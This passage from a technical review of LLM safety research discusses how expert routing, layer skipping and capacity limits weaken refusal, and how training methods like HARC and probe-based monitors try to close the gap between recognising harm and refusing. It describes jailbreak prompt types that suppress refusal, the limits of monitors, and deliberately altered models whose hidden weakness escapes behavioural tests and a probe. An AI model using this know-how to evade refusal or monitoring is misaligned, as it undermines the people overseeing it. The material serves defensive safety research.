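Safety training can also target shared experts, which run on every token. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to the shared experts' weights on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The additions amounted to at most 0.25% of each model's parameters, and all other weights stayed frozen. The table shows the share of requests each model answered before and after training.

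| Model | Harmful requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% |

Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point. Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 96% accuracy at every layer, and training changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The training therefore seems to have changed how the models used the harm signal rather than whether they had one, although probes that work at the first layers may only be detecting vocabulary.

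The researchers directly compared training shared and routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, using a variant of the method that protects existing safety-related neurons. The model answered 13.1% of harmful requests after they trained the shared expert, 22.2% after they trained three routed experts with about the same number of parameters, and 18.8% after they trained ten routed experts. This is the best evidence for the design, but it comes from one model. Attention blocks also run on every token, and the researchers did not test whether training them would work as well.

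A shared expert also can't always compensate for damage to the routed experts. When the researchers disabled the routed-expert neurons that responded most to harmful prompts, Qwen3.5 answered 5.9% of harmful requests without the safety training and 13.2% with it. Meng and colleagues suggest that its shared expert is too small. In the same test, the training reduced the rate from 74.2% to 13.8% in DeepSeekMoE, which has larger shared experts.

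### More experts per token

The evidence for running more experts comes from tests in which models ran fewer experts than in training. Besides the fixed reductions described earlier, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested top-*p* routing, which keeps adding experts until their total weight reaches a threshold. This routing raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 30.1 percentage points.

Running fewer experts saves little time on a busy server. With eight requests at a time, keeping about two thirds of the experts made generation 15% to 28% faster. With 128 requests, the gain was at most 5% in four of the six models. So a service that handles many requests together has little reason to take the risk of running fewer experts.

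We can infer that a model trained to use more experts per token would refuse more reliably, but these experiments don't show it. With more places available, an expert that matters for refusal is less likely to narrowly miss selection, though there is still a cutoff.

### Spreading refusal over many experts

An invented example shows why spreading refusal across experts might help. Suppose a model refuses only if the selected experts supply at least 2 units of support. If one expert supplies 4 units and the router selects it 80% of the time, the model fails to refuse 20% of the time. Now suppose eight experts supply 0.5 units each, and the router selects each of them 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any four are enough, so the model fails about 1% of the time. But if the router always selects or leaves out all eight together, for example because an unusual language or format affects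 them all, the failure rate is 20% again.

The closest measured evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who trained the shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE both alone and together with three routed experts. When they disabled neurons in both kinds of expert, the model answered 4.8% of harmful requests after the combined training, compared with 16.6% after training only the shared expert. With no neurons disabled, however, the model answered more adversarial requests after the combined training (61.8% versus 56.5%). The combined training also changed about twice as many parameters. Researchers disagree about how concentrated refusal is in existing models, so they can't yet say how much these models would gain from spreading it further.

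Developers could also concentrate dangerous knowledge instead of spreading refusal. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves such knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. A failed refusal then does less harm because the model has less to reveal. In Qwen3.5, the method reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4% (guessing would give 25%) and the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. In Gemma 4, however, an existing method called RMU reduced the biology score further and affected MMLU less.

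### Limits on expert capacity

If too many tokens choose the same expert, the others have to wait for it. Some systems therefore limit how many tokens an expert can process. In *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), the limit is

*C* = γ*N*

where *N* is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a chosen factor. For example, if 1,600 tokens each choose eight of 128 experts, the average is 100 tokens per expert, and γ = 1.5 gives a limit of 150. Any further tokens skip that expert or, in some versions, go to a less busy one. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) calls a token "dropped" if no expert processes it. In its image models, when experts chose their tokens, about 15% of tokens were commonly dropped with 16 to 32 experts.

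A dropped token could carry a harm signal past the experts that should respond to it, as in the earlier example of the refusal expert. These works do not study refusal, so it is an inference that this happens in practice. The risk may be greatest under a rule that drops later tokens first, because the template tokens at the end of a prompt, which come after the whole request, seem to matter for refusal.

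The limit usually applies to a whole batch of requests, as *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains. Whether a model refuses one user could therefore depend on what other users asked in the same batch. A cautious design would exempt the template tokens and the first few tokens of the reply from the limit.

### Layer skipping and early exit

Other designs save computation by varying how many layers process each token. With early exit, a token leaves the network at a middle layer, often when the model's next-token prediction is confident. With layer skipping, a token bypasses some layers but continues through later ones. In Mixture-of-Depths, a learned router selects which tokens each layer processes.

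In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) measured how layer skipping affects refusal. They tested FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that can skip any of its last 16 layers, and then made it run every layer on the prompt, the reply or both.

| Model and layers run | Adversarial requests that received harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| FlexiDepth, with skipping | 41.7% | 12.0% |
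| FlexiDepth, all layers for the reply | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| FlexiDepth, all layers for the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| FlexiDepth, all layers for both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Running every layer restored the original level of safety, so the problem came from skipping layers, not from FlexiDepth's training. FlexiDepth's MMLU score was only 1.4 points below the original model's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change. The effect was smaller on plain harmful requests, where harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 12.0% on one benchmark and from 0.3% to 1.6% on another.

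The study also contains a clean example of a routing failure. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. In one case, the probe clearly detected harm in a request for a fake news report, and the model refused. When the researchers skipped layer 21 while the model processed the prompt, the model wrote the report. Skipping layer 21 can't affect the prompt's activations at layer 16, so the harm signal at layer 16 was the same in both runs.

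Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only 6 of 176 cases, so refusal usually survives the loss of a single layer. When the model is already skipping several layers, however, the choice of which layers run can matter a great deal. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 for the prompt cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring the last layer, 32, made no difference. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts.

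Li and Harris did not test early exit, but their results suggest it could be risky. A token that left this model at layer 16 would carry the harm signal without having passed through layers 18 and 20. In Sarvam-30B, where refusal seems to form in the last layers, even a late exit might be risky. This inference assumes that the model learned to refuse at full depth. Training with early exits in place could move refusal to earlier layers. The risk should also be small if the remaining layers check each token before the model outputs it, as in the LayerSkip method, and reject any token the full model would not have chosen.

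The same uncertainty applies to Mixture-of-Depths. A model that learns to refuse while its router is already skipping layers may adapt to the skipping. Adding a router to an already trained model looks riskier. Three versions of one method, Router-Tuning, raised the rate of harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 4.4% to between 35% and 81%. The researchers did not run these versions at full depth, so the extra training may have caused some of the increase.

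SafeDepth trains a router to take safety into account. It changes individual decisions to run or skip a layer, checks whether the complete answer becomes safe, and trains the router to prefer the changes that make it safe. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 30.2% of the adversarial requests, a lower rate than FlexiDepth's but much higher than the original model's. It also used about a third more computation on these requests than the original model because its answers were longer.

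For now, the safer option is to run all the usual layers and experts on the prompt and the first token of the reply, and to save computation afterwards. In the experiments with FlexiDepth and with fewer experts, most of the increase in harmful answers arose at this stage. However, running FlexiDepth at full depth for the prompt alone increased unnecessary refusals, so developers would have to check for both kinds of error.

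### Tests for developers

Developers should measure how often a model refuses the same harmful and harmless requests in several languages and answer formats, using every number of experts, layer-skipping rule and capacity limit they plan to deploy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 8%, a developer needs about 1,050 requests in each condition, or fewer when comparing the same requests across conditions.

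To check whether a probe agrees with the model's behaviour, the developer records whether the probe detects harm in each harmful request and whether the model refuses it.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | Expected result | Possible representation-action gap |
| Probe detects no harm | Probe error, or refusal for another reason | Probe error, or failure to recognise harm |

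The developer should also measure the probe's false alarms on harmless requests. When testing layer skipping, the developer should have the probe read a layer before the first one the model can skip, so that the probe's result stays the same across settings. In Li and Harris's study, 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a positive harm score at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

To test whether refusals are stable under small router changes, the developer can add a little noise to the router's scores, or replace the lowest-ranked selected expert with the next one in the ranking, and count how many refusals become answers. Repeated runs without any change show how much the answers vary anyway. If the system limits expert capacity, the developer should also test the same request in different batches. After new safety training, the developer can force the model to use its earlier routing,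 as Liang and colleagues did, and compare the result with that of an unrelated routing change of the same size.

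## Can the gap be closed by training, or covered by a monitor?

When a model represents harm but answers anyway, developers can train it to act on that representation, or they can leave the model unchanged and have a separate system act on it. Both approaches depend on the model representing the harm.

### Training harmfulness and refusal together

In *HARC* ("Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling"), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to strengthen the harmfulness and refusal signals together. Their method uses two directions for the request, similar to those of Zhao and colleagues, and adds two for the reply.

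| Direction | Where the researchers measured it | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, request | Last token of the request | Harmful and harmless requests |
| Refusal, request | Template token after the request | Harmful and harmless requests |
| Harmfulness, reply | First 32 tokens of the reply | Harmful and harmless replies |
| Refusal, reply | First 32 tokens of the reply | Refusals and harmful replies |

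In Llama-3.1-8B, the two request directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. The cosine similarity between the two reply directions also falls, from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. The separation is less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where the reply directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27.

The researchers then measured these signals for three types of adversarial prompt that had worked against Llama. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal intact but weakened the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code weakened both. Rewritten requests pushed the harm signal below zero but activated the refusal direction, and the model answered them anyway. Activation of the refusal direction is therefore a doubtful sign that the model will refuse. Like Arditi and colleagues' direction, it may partly reflect harm.

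Once the model began to reply, the harm signal was strong for the persona prompts and rewritten requests, and moderate for the requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful. The evidence is suggestive, but they measured the signal for each type of prompt at the token where it peaked, which makes the signals look stronger.

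HARC trains the model at the layers where the four directions are most clearly distinct, first two layers and later four. Let *p*(harm) be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let *p*(refusal) be the corresponding value at the template token. For a harmful request, the training loss is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − *p*(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − *p*(refusal))

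If *p*(harm) is 0.6 and *p*(refusal) is 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. The same loss applies to the reply directions. Another term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and a final term penalises changes to its predictions on harmless ones.

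The name "coupling" is slightly misleading because the two loss terms are separate. The loss pushes the refusal signal equally hard whether *p*(harm) is 0.6 or 0, so it doesn't require refusal to depend on the harm signal. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect.

### Results of the training

The table shows results before and after training. A judge model rated the harmfulness of replies to four types of adversarial prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this an attack success rate, but it doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeeded.

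| Model | Harmfulness of replies | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

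The replies became much less harmful, with almost no loss of general ability. Needless refusals mostly fell in the smaller models but rose in both larger ones. The paper describes needless refusals in the larger models as close to the original level, but on CoCoNot they rose more than fivefold in Qwen2.5-72B.

HARC compares well with the alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the harmfulness score to 0.157 but raised refusals on XSTest to 23.9%. Adding a refusal vector while the model runs reduced the score only to 0.355 and raised those refusals to 28.3%. Steering also had weak results in medical triage. HARC's scores for the two smaller models are all multiples of 0.01, while many of the other scores are not. The researchers may simply have rounded them, but if they used a different scoring rule, the comparison is unreliable.

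The coupling terms seem to help. On three types of adversarial prompt, training Llama without them reduced the harmfulness score from 0.492 to 0.233, and training with them reduced it to 0.120. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. Training on only the request directions worked about as well against these attacks, with scores of 0.120 in Llama and 0.147 in Qwen. The study doesn't test strengthening only the refusal signal, so it doesn't show whether strengthening the harm signal as well makes a difference.

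HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, where the score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. Chua and colleagues suggest that the activations for such requests are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the loss almost no gradient to change them. But if *p* is the cosine between an activation *h* and a direction, its gradient with respect to *h* has length √(1 − *p*²)/‖*h*‖, which is greatest when *h* is perpendicular to the direction. A simpler explanation is that training on other harmful requests doesn't generalise well to ones the model fails to recognise.

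The repair is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, about as quickly as it reverses ordinary safety fine-tuning. Repairing the refusal cliff took only 700 examples, so a small amount of data can apparently strengthen or weaken the link between recognition and refusal. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC.

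### Letting a monitor act on the signal

A monitor can block a request or send it to a human reviewer when a probe detects harm, even if the model would have answered. The representation-action gap makes this attractive, because the probe may detect a danger that the answer does not reveal. Latent Guard, for example, caught many of the harmful requests that chat models had answered.

Written reasoning can also leave out information. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that could identify a model's final answer while the model was still writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and stresses the need for audits that examine more than the written reasoning.

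Probes also require little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a separate language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini models.

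The researchers also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classifies requests when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. With the language model handling about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

Probes trained on short inputs worked less well on long ones. Suppose a probe gives each of 50 harmful tokens a score of 5 and each of 9,950 harmless tokens a score of −1. The average is −0.97, so a monitor that averages over tokens would miss the harm. Kramár and colleagues' design uses the highest score instead, which works better on long inputs, but their probes did not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

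A monitor could also correct the model's activations instead of blocking its answer. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests this on a task in which models must keep track of which item goes with which. The method steers the activations towards a probe's answer only when the probe and the model's output disagree. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested. The result suggests that steering may work better when it depends on the particular error, but the task did not involve safety.

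### Detecting a situation and predicting an action

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports probes that detect when an agent has encountered malicious instructions hidden in its input. Even against attacks designed to evade them, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.956 in two models. The researchers also ran records of other models' activity through Qwen3-8B and applied its probe, and they suggest that a small open model could monitor closed models this way. Such a monitor can detect malicious instructions, but it has no access to the internal state of the model about to act.

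In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper for ICML 2026, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether internal signals can warn of harmful behaviour before it happens, and reported three negative results.

- One direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model. But its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply that the researchers had started.
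- In Llama-3.1-8B, activations at the end of an unsafe opening revealed the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, training on one subject gave no benefit on another.
- In Gemma-3-27B, directions for emotions seemed meaningful in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. But two prompts with the same beginning produced indistinguishable activations until the point where they diverged. Steering along the emotion directions also looked less specific when the researchers compared it with steering along directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and weather.

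The identical activations in the third test are unavoidable because these models process text from left to right. A probe can't warn of an action whose cause has not yet appeared in the input.

These failures matter more when monitoring agents than when monitoring harmful requests. Blocking a harmful request is reasonable whether or not the model would have refused it. But an agent that handles confidential email is often in a position to do harm, so an alarm that responds only to the situation would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

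### False alarms and changing thresholds

Developers would prefer not to retrain a monitor each time they release a new version of a model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1.

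The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before, with AUROC on XSTest changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. Rotation need not hurt a probe, because changes in the activations perpendicular to the probe's own direction don't affect its score.

The probes were much less reliable at telling dangerous prompts from prompts that only sound dangerous. On OR-Bench, another set of prompts, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts. On the base models, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

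When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, 900 are benign but alarming, and 99,000 are ordinary. A monitor that flags 70% of the harmful requests, 35% of the benign but alarming ones, and 1% of the ordinary ones raises 70 correct alarms and 1,305 false ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are correct.

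Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it measures only the order of the scores.

Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text. The probes' advantage in AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench. The probes are therefore probably detecting, in part, how harmful a prompt looks. Tsatsos didn't record whether the models answered the prompts, so the study can't show how often the probes would have caught a representation-action gap.

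Asking the model to classify the request can make a probe more accurate. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, applied the probe at the end of the instruction, and removed the instruction before the model replied. This raised average AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised average AUROC by 3.8 points, and asking for a meaningless "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6.

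This is useful for monitoring, but it makes the probe weaker evidence of a representation-action gap. As in Bugaud's study, a model that identifies a harm when asked may not represent it as clearly when it answers the request.

### Differences between models

A monitor can also fail because the model doesn't keep the relevant information in a form that a probe can read. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, studied this for next-token prediction errors. Output confidence already reveals many of these errors, so Carmichael measured how well a probe's score correlated with the size of the error after controlling for confidence and activation norm. Across 13 models, these controls removed an average of 58% of the correlation.

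Among the Pythia models, the remaining correlation was about 0.10 in the three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and 0.21 to 0.38 in the six other configurations. Two of these models were compared over the course of training. Both had the signal early on, but the one with 24 layers and 16 heads later lost most of it, even as its predictions improved. A developer could therefore make a model harder to monitor without noticing any loss of ability.

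Mistral 7B kept the signal and Llama-3.1-8B did not, although their architectures are broadly similar, so architecture is not the only factor, despite the title. Carmichael attributes such differences partly to training. These results concern prediction errors rather than harm, and Llama-3.1-8B did have a clear harm signal in Chua and colleagues' study. A developer therefore has to test each kind of signal separately in each model.

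### Safe answers and the audit gap

Several of the models described earlier answered requests that they represented as harmful, so an accurate probe is not enough to establish that a model behaves safely. Behavioural tests that count only refusals can miss slanted or false answers, and even a model that answers safely in every test may not be internally robust and may be easy to make unsafe.

*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests certify and what an intervention reveals. To show that this gap can exist, the researchers trained altered versions of three small models that refused harmful requests as usual but complied when the researchers added a particular small vector to their activations at a middle layer. The table gives the result for the original model first, then the altered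 one.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Harmful requests answered after a small, optimised change to the activations | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning until the model answered 80% | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

For the optimised change, the researchers ran a separate test in which they searched for a harmful change without using the vector from training. Random changes of the same size made the altered models answer at most 12% of the requests. An automated search for adversarial text also succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the altered Llama model, compared with 16% against the original. The weakness can therefore help even an attacker who has no control over the activations, although the researchers tested this in only one model.

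A probe didn't distinguish between the original and altered models. It was trained to separate refusals from compliant answers using activations from the reply, so it naturally classified the altered models' refusals as refusals. At the end of the request, before any reply, the altered models' middle-layer activations resembled those of a harmful model. A probe at that position might have detected the problem, though finding the right direction required a harmful version of the same model for comparison. The study shows that one reasonable probe can miss a hidden weakness, but it doesn't show that every probe would.

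Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They also tested four released safety-trained models and found no large weakness of this kind. The clearest sign of it was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push in a harmful direction, compared with 8 after a random push.

A developer who combines safety training with a monitor should also test them together. Suppose the trained model still answers 10% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 20%. If these failures are independent, 2% of harmful requests get through both. If the monitor misses every request that the model answers, 10% get through. Failures are likely to overlap when both defences depend on the same harm signal, for example if a monitor used HARC's directions to detect requests disguised as code.
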